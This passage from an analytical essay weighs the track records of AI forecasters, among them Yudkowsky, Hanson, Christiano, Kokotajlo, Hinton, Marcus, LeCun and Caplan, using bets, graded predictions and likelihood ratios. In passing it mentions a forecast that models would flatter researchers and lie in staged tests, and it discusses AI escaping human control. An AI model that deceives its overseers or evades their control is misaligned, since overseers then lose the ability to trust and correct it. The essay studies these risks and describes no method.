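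One critic answered that Yudkowsky's examples were not a track record, because nobody had defined success in advance and there were no probabilities to score. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that the same critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list, which had no scores either. That complaint seems fair. The critic replied that someone who boasts of his foresight invites people to bring up his mistakes. This justifies mentioning the mistakes, but it doesn't make them better evidence than successes of the same kind.

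The argument with Christiano also revealed a limit on what anyone could learn from a forecasting record. Yudkowsky said he expected life to go on much as usual until the world suddenly started to end, so for the next few years he and Christiano would often predict that the same trends would continue. Christiano replied that, if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim five years later that the world had looked the way he said. If two theories give near-term events the same probabilities, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many of those events someone predicts. Christiano suspected they did disagree about some near-term questions and offered to bet on almost anything.

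### Scoring the debate with Hanson

Starting in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether a single AI might improve itself so fast that within weeks or hours it would be far more capable than anything else in the world. They called this "FOOM". In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn searched some 700 pages of the debate for predictions that could now be checked against strong evidence. Using a single document made it harder to cherry-pick. For each prediction, 1a3orn asked whether the next fifteen years would have surprised Yudkowsky's followers or Hanson's more.

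| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer, according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
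| Do improvements in one AI project help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can AI do without the knowledge humans have built up? | Largely, with the right design | No | Unclear |
| Will a few deep insights be enough? | Yes, about ten or fewer | No, it will take many small ones | Depends on the reading |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him. The question about computing power counted heavily. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. But the computing power that researchers used to train AI doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and AI's improvement nearly always depended on this growth. The answer to the question about human knowledge is less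 clear. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but language models, which are far more general, learn from a large part of everything people have written.

By the time of this debate, Yudkowsky had stopped naming dates and said he didn't know even the decade in which AI would arrive, so he seems to have corrected one of the mistakes on Garfinkel's list. But he still believed that a small team with the right insight could outdo everyone else, which is the belief that 1a3orn scores most harshly.

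1a3orn thought Hanson did better because he relied on ideas from economics that had already made successful predictions, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas that seemed to explain facts he already knew, such as how human brains evolved from those of apes. Yudkowsky's ideas had accommodated the evidence but had not yet predicted anything. Seven questions from one debate are too few to establish this explanation, though it is the one a predictivist would expect.

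Other readers scored the debate differently. One pointed out that Hanson had expected AI to make use of Cyc's database well before it could make use of ordinary human writing, and language models have proved this wrong. Hanson had also dismissed as fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. If these two forecasts are counted, Yudkowsky's record might well equal Hanson's. Another reader, commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, suspected that Hanson would not have accepted 1a3orn's account of his predictions. Yudkowsky later recalled arguing in the debate that simple designs would be good at many different tasks, but 1a3orn could not find a clear statement of this in the text. One reviewer concluded that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still seriously dispute how it turned out after the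 facts are in.

1a3orn first reported that Hanson put the chance of "doom" from AI below 1% and Yudkowsky above 99%, then withdrew the comparison because the two mean different things by the word. Hanson would welcome some futures that Yudkowsky would call doom. A reader who trusts Hanson's record may therefore find his low figure less reassuring if she would dislike the future he has in mind.

Yudkowsky's misses count more against some parts of his theory than others. They make it less likely that one AI will suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world. Garfinkel thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depended on such a jump, but one of Yudkowsky's defenders denies that they ever did. If AI could also escape human control over several years, with many companies at about the same level, Hanson's successes offer little reassurance.

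### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one near-term question on which they disagreed. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians try to solve six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's contest could earn a gold medal under its time limits. In November 2021 Christiano had put the probability of this at 8% and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%.

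In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results at gold-medal level. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI had tested its model outside the competition. Christiano later confirmed that the answer was yes. Their figures give these likelihood ratios for Yudkowsky over Christiano:

$$\text{gold: } \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \qquad\qquad \text{no gold: } \frac{0.84}{0.92} \approx 0.91$$

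A reader who started with even odds on which man was the better forecaster should now favor Yudkowsky by two to one at most. Christiano had described this in advance as one "bit" of credit, which doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would need to win about seven independent bets like this for the odds to pass 100 to 1. If there had been no gold medal, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit.

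Even a factor of two may be too large. One commenter would have changed the two men's relative weight by only about 5%, because neither had put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that his rule was unreasonable as general advice. Both men also thought a gold medal unlikely. Someone who had said 50% would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of about 3 and Christiano by a factor of more than 6. Another commenter, who took Yudkowsky's side, believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. If so, the result is better evidence of their judgment than of Yudkowsky's.

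Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. In 2025 neither company's model did. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's problems were fairly easy by Olympiad standards, which had happened only one other time since 2000, and that solving those five was just enough for gold. It concludes that the medals showed little beyond what models had already shown earlier in 2025. Yudkowsky still deserves most of the credit, since the bet was about what people expected in 2021. But the result fits a warning from a former contestant, who commented on the bet that an AI might win gold in a year with convenient problems while the hardest ones were still far beyond it.

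The bet tested a belief about how quickly AI can improve in a field with hardly any trend to extend. Christiano said it had little bearing on the main point in dispute, which was whether progress in crowded and profitable fields is gradual. Even so, he had expected a gold medal to raise his probability of a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability in a short time, from 30% to 50%. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, slightly more than Yudkowsky's credit as a forecaster. This update doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's reliability, because Christiano would have learned the same thing about AI from the medals if Yudkowsky had never bet on them.

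### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" tells a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026, so it covers far more than a single bet. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, and he told Collier that he never expected every detail to come true. But he offered the story as his best guess, so it counts as a weak endorsement.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years:

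| Year of the story | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of correct predictions falls from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of longer-range predictions. Some of the successes were precise. Kokotajlo wrote that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a reader of the evaluation pointed to a model from that year that had used about 3 × 10²⁵. Kokotajlo was wrong that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 and that interest in chatbots would fade. The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, mostly by intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. A stricter or more independent grader might have given lower scores, although the worst misses were all on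 questions that the grader considered hard.

Kokotajlo reviewed his predictions for later years himself in the interview with Collier. He counted the arrival of AI assistants in 2026 as a success, along with the step from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to agents. He admitted that he was largely wrong about propaganda. His story has AI-driven propaganda and censorship splitting the internet by 2026, with liberals and conservatives each using their own technology, and this did not happen. Some of his other predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and by his account the number is already in the billions. Astral Codex Ten also mentions that American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, years before he predicted them.

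Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly did not. She thinks AI forecasters got the technical side right largely by trusting straight-line trends, even when the results sounded like science fiction. If Kokotajlo did this, his 19 successes are much weaker evidence than 19 independent ones, because many of them follow from one belief, that companies would keep training larger models and these would keep getting better. That belief has now passed a severe test. Also, few people seem to have written down such a detailed story in 2021, so his was not simply the best of thousands of guesses.

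*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses this record as a credential, listing "previous forecasting successes" alongside trends, war games and expert feedback among the things that informed its scenario. When Collier asked how far the 2021 essay should raise her trust in the new scenario, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He explained that the essay had covered the few steps from text predictors to agents. *AI 2027* continues through several more, including new kinds of AI design and an intelligence explosion, and each one adds another chance of error.

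In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the 2025 results item by item, and these were uneven. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of the one forecast. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion. One of the scenario's authors later said on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved even further ahead of the forecast.

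The forecasters graded themselves, though they did not choose the most flattering method. They averaged by category because nearly half the predictions were about computing power, which gave 65% in February. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. They also admitted that some of their correct statements were easy, including one that was already true when they published it. Because of an error, their published graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete rose faster than their model should have produced. Actual growth has been 66% of the pace on the graph, but 104% of the pace the model should have produced. A strict grader would use the published graph, since that is what readers saw.

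A pace of 65% or 75% means little without knowing how other forecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most. *AI 2027* overestimated progress, but its error may well have been smaller. Respondents to a survey of AI forecasts also expected too high a SWE-bench score for the end of 2025, as *AI 2027* did.

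The scenario's title has also caused some confusion about what its authors predicted. They thought 2027 was the most likely year for general AI, but their median estimates were later. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. He then moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, that will count against him, but much less than if he had been sure of the date.

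So far, the forecasts in both scenarios have mainly tested beliefs about how fast AI improves and how much money it attracts. The theory that superintelligent AI may turn on humanity also depends on what goals such systems will have. The events in *AI 2027* that concern those goals are still in the future. *AI 2027* did forecast that models in 2025 would flatter researchers and occasionally lie to them in staged tests, but optimists could easily have agreed.

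### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made much of modern AI possible, has warned since 2023 that AI may escape human control. His doubters like to cite his 2016 statement that we should stop training radiologists because within five years deep learning would obviously read scans better than they could. He added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the forecast as missed, under the heading "Radiologists obsolete" and with a deadline of 2021.

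Hinton's confidence makes this mistake count heavily against his record. He gave no number, but suppose he was 95% sure of his five-year forecast and a more cautious colleague was 30% sure. The forecast's failure is then 14 times as probable by the colleague's figure as by Hinton's, a far larger ratio than the one between Yudkowsky and Christiano over the Olympiad.

The forecast combined two beliefs, that neural networks would learn to do expert work and that this would soon make the experts unnecessary. The second has proved much less accurate, because radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals change slowly. Hinton's warnings rest mainly on the first. The failed forecast is a good reason to distrust his dates, and so to think the danger may be further off than he suggests, but it is very weak evidence about whether people could control an AI more intelligent than themselves.

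The radiology forecast is also only one item from a long career. AI Forecast Ledger collects the loudest predictions about AI, and four of the five it has settled were misses, so a forecast that appears there is more likely than most to have been rash. The argument also leaves out Hinton's best-known success. He kept working on neural networks for decades while most of his field considered them a dead end. Anyone who counts the radiology forecast against him should count this in his favor, although both are evidence about what neural networks can do, not about whether they will obey us.

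## The records of writers who doubt AI risk

An AI sceptic may doubt that AI will soon be very capable, that very capable AI would endanger humanity, or both. Nearly all the sceptics' forecasts whose dates have passed are about capability, so they mostly test the first doubt.

Marcus doubts AI's capability but worries about its harms. Improve the News' *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying in 2023 that "we could have what I would call catastrophic risk rather than existential risk". His admirers still tend to treat his record on both as a single thing. The podcast Keen On America calls his warnings about AI "eerily accurate" and asks whether he is a Cassandra who sees the future before Silicon Valley does.

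### Marcus on capability, reliability, business and harm

In *Review of past predictions*, written at the end of 2024, Marcus went through his earlier forecasts and made 25 new ones, sorted by confidence. The table groups some of his forecasts by subject. He gave none of them a numerical probability.

| Subject | Forecast | Date | Position in late 2026 | Background belief at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
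| Capability | Making language models larger will stop paying off | 2022 | Disputed | Neural networks need more than data and size |
| Capability | AI will not be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Right | General intelligence is a long way off |
| Reliability | Models will go on making things up throughout 2025 | 2024 | Right | Language models have no firm grip on facts |
| Business | OpenAI might end up like WeWork, an office company whose value collapsed | 2023 | Has not happened | AI companies will struggle to make money |
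| Business | OpenAI might not get another big round of funding | By 2024 | Wrong | Investors will lose patience |
| Harm | People will die in incidents involving chatbots | 2022 | Right, from 2023 | Companies release products that are not safe |
| Harm | AI-generated misinformation will do great damage | 2022 | Widespread, but Marcus found the effects smaller than he had feared | Cheap falsehoods will change what people believe |

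The first forecast is the hardest to score. If "Deep learning is hitting a wall" meant that neural networks would soon stop getting much better, it was badly wrong. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a test of AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the problems right, at an average cost of under three dollars.

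Marcus now describes his main 2022 claim more narrowly, saying that scaling up training data would not by itself cure made-up facts and bad reasoning. This version is hard to refute because, besides scaling up, AI companies trained models to reason step by step and gave them tools. In the physics test, Astra could search the literature and write scripts for symbolic calculations. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, so he deserves some credit for this. But few people who read his title in 2022 would have expected a neural network to do research-level physics four years later.

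Marcus's forecasts about reliability have held up better. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist on 1,000 economics papers that AI agents wrote. An AI checker found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842. A separate check of 100 papers from the top five economics journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, and the journals had already selected their papers, so the gap may be misleading. Even so, a reader who trusted Marcus would have been right to check AI's work carefully but would have underestimated what AI could do.

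Marcus's specific examples of AI weaknesses have held up less well than his general categories. Scott Alexander, in a passage quoted in the wiki entry *Gary Marcus*, notes that later models quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus stressed, for example, that models were weak at compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts correctly, such as drawing the right objects in the right places. Alexander (2025) won a bet that image generators would soon learn to do this. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he has reasons to judge Marcus harshly, but anyone can check this by giving the old questions to a new model. The claim that models have trouble with "reasoning" is more difficult to disprove, because Marcus can always look for a harder question that they get wrong.

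### Who scored Marcus

In March 2024 Marcus made seven predictions for the year and later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". At his request, a critic on a forum where many people worry about AI risk also scored them, giving him 3.25 out of 7.

Marcus and the critic disagreed mainly about what the predictions meant. Marcus had expected seven to ten GPT-4-level models, and the critic counted more than twenty. Marcus replied that there had been only about two when he wrote, and that people had been surprised when he said there would be more. He had also expected modest profits. The critic pointed to the huge profits of the chip company Nvidia, which Marcus excluded. The critic judged "modest lasting corporate adoption" by how many companies were trying AI, while Marcus judged it by how few had got beyond trials.

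The most interesting dispute was over Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance", which he explained as no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. The critic marked this false because models that reason step by step arrived in 2024. Marcus objected that he had said how to judge the prediction and had been right by that standard. He has a point. In January 2024 a prediction market gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before 2025. If Marcus was 80% sure it would not, he gained a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.24, or 3.3, over the market. But that credit is for forecasting one company's release schedule, and his broader belief that progress was slowing did much worse.

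Marcus graded his 2025 list himself too, and counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Many of them said that something familiar would continue, such as copyright lawsuits or light regulation in America. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce that year, and probably less than 5%. As one reader pointed out, even 5% in a single year would be massive. Suppose Marcus gave each of the 17 predictions a 95% chance and a rival gave each 85%. If the predictions were independent, 16 hits and one miss would favor Marcus by a factor of only about 2. But they were not independent, since the forecasts of unreliability, made-up facts, reasoning errors and undependable agents were nearly the same.

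In the largest count, a writer who posts as davegoldblatt used Claude and ChatGPT in March 2026 to score 2,218 claims from Marcus's newsletter against the evidence. They scored Marcus as right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms. Scoring every testable claim avoids cherry-picking, but it gives a complaint about a product already on sale the same weight as a forecast about the next five years. Both graders are also made by companies that Marcus criticises.

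Some of his predictions for 2026 will be hard to grade. He wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble, but added that valuations might rise before they fell. He also expected his predictions to do worse in 2026 than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

### The bet with Brundage

Marcus has also offered to back his views with money. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to a bet on general AI. Two years later, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, a bet he would have won. An investor proposed raising the stake to ten million dollars.

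Marcus did make a bet in December 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins if a panel acceptable to both men decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he loses.

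At these odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks AI has at least a 91% chance (20,000/22,000) of succeeding, while Marcus needs to think he has only a 9% chance of winning. Accepting the bet therefore implies a bold forecast by Brundage but almost nothing about what Marcus expects, and both men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. On Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Marcus wins, his likelihood ratio over those forecasters will be only 1.2, even if he was certain of winning, whereas Brundage's would be at least 5 if he wins.

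Marcus would also win if AI did seven of the ten tasks but failed to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make the Nobel-calibre discovery. That result would do little to reassure someone who fears AI that can do the other seven.

### LeCun on what language models cannot learn

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. He thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

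Yann LeCun's clearest failed forecast comes from an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He argued that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no text explains this, so a language model would never learn it, however large it became. Chatbots were soon able to say correctly what happens to the object. LeCun gave no probability, but "never" implies one near zero, so the miss counts heavily against his belief that models cannot pick up physical common sense from text.

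LeCun might reply that a model can give the right answer without understanding it. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart". This may be true, but a better model couldn't refute it, so he shouldn't get credit for it as a forecast.

LeCun's broader claim, that models which write text one piece at a time are not the way to superhuman intelligence, is still unsettled. He discusses it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), and by January 2026 he was warning that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). Part of his reasoning, as Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World*, is that a small child has already taken in about as much raw information through sight as the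 largest models get from text, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But companies now train models on images as well as text, and on the results of the models' own attempts at problems, so LeCun could be right that text alone isn't enough and still be wrong about where these systems will end up.

In Gamble's interview, LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he agrees that language models work well. Because of this exception, the physics results, which rest largely on mathematics, don't count against him. His theory accommodates the models' success in these two fields, but everyone could already see that success when he explained it. The theory would have deserved more credit if he had named the fields in advance.

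LeCun also says in *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, but "we still don't have self-driving cars" despite millions of hours of training data. Taken literally, the claim about self-driving cars is false. Even Marcus, a frequent critic of AI, acknowledged at the end of 2024 that driverless cars were operating in a modest number of cities. LeCun's point that these systems need far more practice than people do is more defensible.

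Rivals have also judged LeCun's predictions. In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, the writer, apparently Marcus, recalls that LeCun thought a machine like AlphaGo unlikely two weeks before its success became public. Another reader replied that anyone who didn't know about AlphaGo would have said the same. This is fair, since a mistake that nearly everyone made is weak evidence against any one person. LeCun and Marcus agree about much of what is wrong with language models, but they are also rivals for the credit. LeCun also has a professional stake, because he is promoting a different design that would learn how the physical world behaves.

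### Caplan's winning streak

The economist Bryan Caplan cites his betting record as evidence of his own good judgment. In January 2020 he wrote on the economics site Econlib that he had won all 20 of his bets that had come due. He wrote that someone who wins one bet may be lucky, but someone who wins 14 out of 14 "almost certainly has superior knowledge and judgment". By early 2023 his winning streak had reached 24.

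If each bet had been a coin toss, the chance of 24 wins in a row would have been about 1 in 17 million. But readers of Caplan's blog have suggested that he picks bets he is very likely to win. If he had a 95% chance of winning each one, his chance of winning all 24 was 29%. One win was also close. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left 30 days after the deadline. His record shows skill at finding people who would give him even odds on things that were unlikely to happen, but it is weaker evidence that he can tell when the status quo is about to end.

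In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics midterm, Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not be getting A's on his midterms by 30 January 2029. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies are heavily oversold and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. By the 2029 deadline, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks the grading is unfair.

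OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded its answers to the old exam himself and tried to be as picky as Caplan. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan then gave the model 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. To check whether it might have memorised the answers, he set it an exam for an entirely new course, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top score. Caplan's grades are unusually trustworthy because he stood to lose money and face by awarding them.

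The bet runs until 2029. Caplan did not concede in 2023, and gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning through luck. But he admitted that "base rates have clearly failed me", and his forecast was plainly wrong. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If that mix means each of six exams has an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five As is 7 in 64, or 11%. Barnett had reason to accept even odds only if he put his own chance of winning above 50%, so a win would give him a likelihood ratio of at least 4.5 over Caplan.

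The obvious explanation for Caplan's mistake is that he was betting outside his subject. He knew better than anyone what an A on his exams required, but not how fast AI was improving. Knowing the subject of a test doesn't seem to help much in judging AI's progress. The mathematician Daniel Litt was an expert on mathematics papers, and he was also wrong about AI. In August 2026 he conceded a bet about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

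The rule that had won Caplan so many bets failed here. As one reader told him, someone who always bets against new technologies will be right more than 95% of the time but miss every one that transforms the world. A long run of successes with such a rule is therefore no reason to trust it about a technology that may be an exception.

### The slow spread of AI through the economy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI's effects will be slow even if the technology improves quickly. Researchers have to invent a method, then companies have to build products with it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI would likewise take decades to transform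 the economy, and that it would spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They gave no probability for this forecast, and they object to putting probabilities on AI catastrophes.

The evidence from the first two years is mixed. Sales grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat the forecast in *AI 2027*, and one forecaster who recorded her predictions in December 2024 found that she had overestimated test scores but greatly underestimated revenue. Surveys by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Census Bureau had already shown the share of firms using AI growing by more than 70% a year, though from a low base.

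However, organisations still use AI for far less than it can do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35-person White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. Many economists, including friends and former colleagues, disliked the suggestion. He already sees difficult issues in certain "pockets" of the labor market, but these fall well short of a transformed economy. One reason for the delay may be that somebody has to check AI's work, as the errors in AI-written economics papers suggest.

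Narayanan and Kapoor expected such a gap, but so did many people who think it will close within ten years. Three bets will test the disagreement more directly. Caplan describes one in *Explosive Growth Bet* and another in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the third.

| Sceptics | Opponents | The sceptics lose if | Deadline | Sceptics' stake against opponents' | Confidence at which the sceptics break even |
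|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | Barnett | World output exceeds its previous peak by 30% in any year | Start of 2043 | $2,000 to $500, adjusted for stock prices | 80% |
| Caplan | Holden Karnofsky | World output reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it | End of 2044 | $5,000 to $1,000 | 83% |
| Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen | US output per person exceeds its previous peak by 15% within a year | End of 2033 | $240,000 to $60,000 | 80% |

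These sceptics have taken a real risk of being wrong, because they lose money on average unless they are at least 80% likely to win. Caplan argues that every new technology runs into hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, and that nobody can double the world's output in a year if a building permit takes ten years. But Barnett needs growth of only 30% to win, which is less than the doubling Caplan argues against. Caplan also judges his own bet with Karnofsky. He has earned some trust in that role because he gave GPT-4 an A at his own expense.

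Growth in 2026 has been far below all of these thresholds, but this is very weak evidence for the sceptics. Someone who gives the third bet's condition a 20% chance of coming true by 2033 might give it about 3% in any one year. A year in which it doesn't come true then favors a complete sceptic, who gives it no chance, by a factor of only 1.03. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has held up so far, but it hasn't yet passed a severe test.

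### Doubting power and doubting danger

If only powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, a sceptic's doubts about power and about danger combine like this:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{powerful AI})$$

Suppose someone gives powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving within a few decades, and gives catastrophe a 5% chance if it does, so she estimates the risk at 1%. After several failed forecasts, she raises the chance of powerful AI arriving to 80%. She has no reason yet to change the 5%, so her estimate of the risk rises to 4%. She can still hold her theory that powerful AI would probably be safe, but anyone who relied on her original estimate used a figure that she now thinks was four times too low.

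Failed capability forecasts count against the 5% only if she had the same reason for both doubts. Caplan's case may be like this. In 2017 he bet Yudkowsky that the world would not end before 2030, and he made the same bet with Greg Colburn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). He paid Colburn $250 and gets back $500, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still around on 1 January 2030. He admits that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but still scoffs at the idea that it will kill everyone. If he scoffs because dramatic predictions about technology nearly always fail, GPT-4's exam results are some evidence against him, since that rule failed for exams. The results don't bear on any separate reason he has to think that people could control very capable AI.

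Caplan's end-of-the-world bets won't settle this either. Nobody would be left to record a loss, and if people survive until 2030, his record will gain a factor of only 1.1 over that of someone who gave extinction by then a 10% chance.

LeCun's mistake about the table should likewise make us less confident that language models are too limited to be dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers could make a more capable system obey them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of danger depends more on their forecast that AI will spread slowly, which would give people time to find and correct problems. If AI spread through the economy in five years, they would have less reason to expect society to cope.

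Marcus will lose his bet with Brundage if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and losing would give him more reason to worry, because the danger he warned about would be closer. When he made the bet, he was already concerned about what rapid progress might bring if researchers didn't also make major progress in aligning AI with human values. Brundage, who expected very rapid progress, thought there should be "brakes".

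## Whether accuracy carries over to other questions

Someone who has forecast AI's test scores well may be no better than anyone else at judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe. According to Magnus, Barnes explains how successful predictions make a scientist more credible, but not how far that credibility extends. Magnus warns against treating an expert as a "general purpose truth machine". We trust an elderly physicist less about vitamins or a recent election than about physics.

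The physicist's expertise clearly doesn't extend to elections. Magnus's harder example is an expert on viruses, who knows a lot about viral infections and less about bacterial ones, although the two can look the same to a patient. The patient needs some idea of what is causing his illness to know whether she is the right person to ask. Magnus cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil and others, who found that even preschoolers expect an expert to know about things that share underlying causes, which are often hidden.

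A reader may turn to a track record because she can't judge the theory. But to decide whether good forecasts of test scores have any bearing on catastrophe, she still needs a view of what would cause one. Yudkowsky expects catastrophe to follow almost automatically once AI is capable enough. If he is right, someone who can forecast capability can forecast most of what matters. If the outcome depends more on how companies train their systems and how governments react, a record on capability covers only a small part of the question. People who disagree about AI risk will therefore often disagree about whose record is relevant.

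Magnus compares trusting an expert to using a microscope. We can test a weak microscope on things that a sharp-eyed person can also see. When we point it at something slightly too small for the naked eye, it is still the same instrument, which is a positive reason to keep trusting it. We can then check a stronger microscope against the weak one where their ranges overlap, and work our way down to smaller things. Magnus doesn't think we can extend a general principle, such as preferring simple explanations, in the same way, because simple explanations of visible and invisible things may have little in common.

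A forecaster who is accurate on one question may not be accurate on another, because she may not be using the same knowledge or method. An analyst who forecasts chip output by phoning factories can't forecast extinction that way. An analyst who looks for similar past cases can try the same method on extinction, but she may not find any.

### AI questions with common causes

For each question about AI, a reader can ask which factors would decide the answer and whether anyone has already made forecasts that depended on them.

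| Question | What mostly decides the answer | Forecasts that have already tested this |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power will companies use to train AI? | Investment and chip supply | Kokotajlo's on the largest training runs |
| How well will AI do on hard tests? | Computing power, data and training methods | Many, including the Olympiad bet |
| How quickly will AI change work? | Costs, laws and how organisations adapt | Some, including those on revenue and radiologists |
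| Will AI systems have goals their makers did not intend? | What systems learn in training | Very few, such as the forecast in *AI 2027* that models would lie in staged tests |
| If so, will people notice and stop them in time? | Monitoring, institutions and how capable the systems are | Hardly any |

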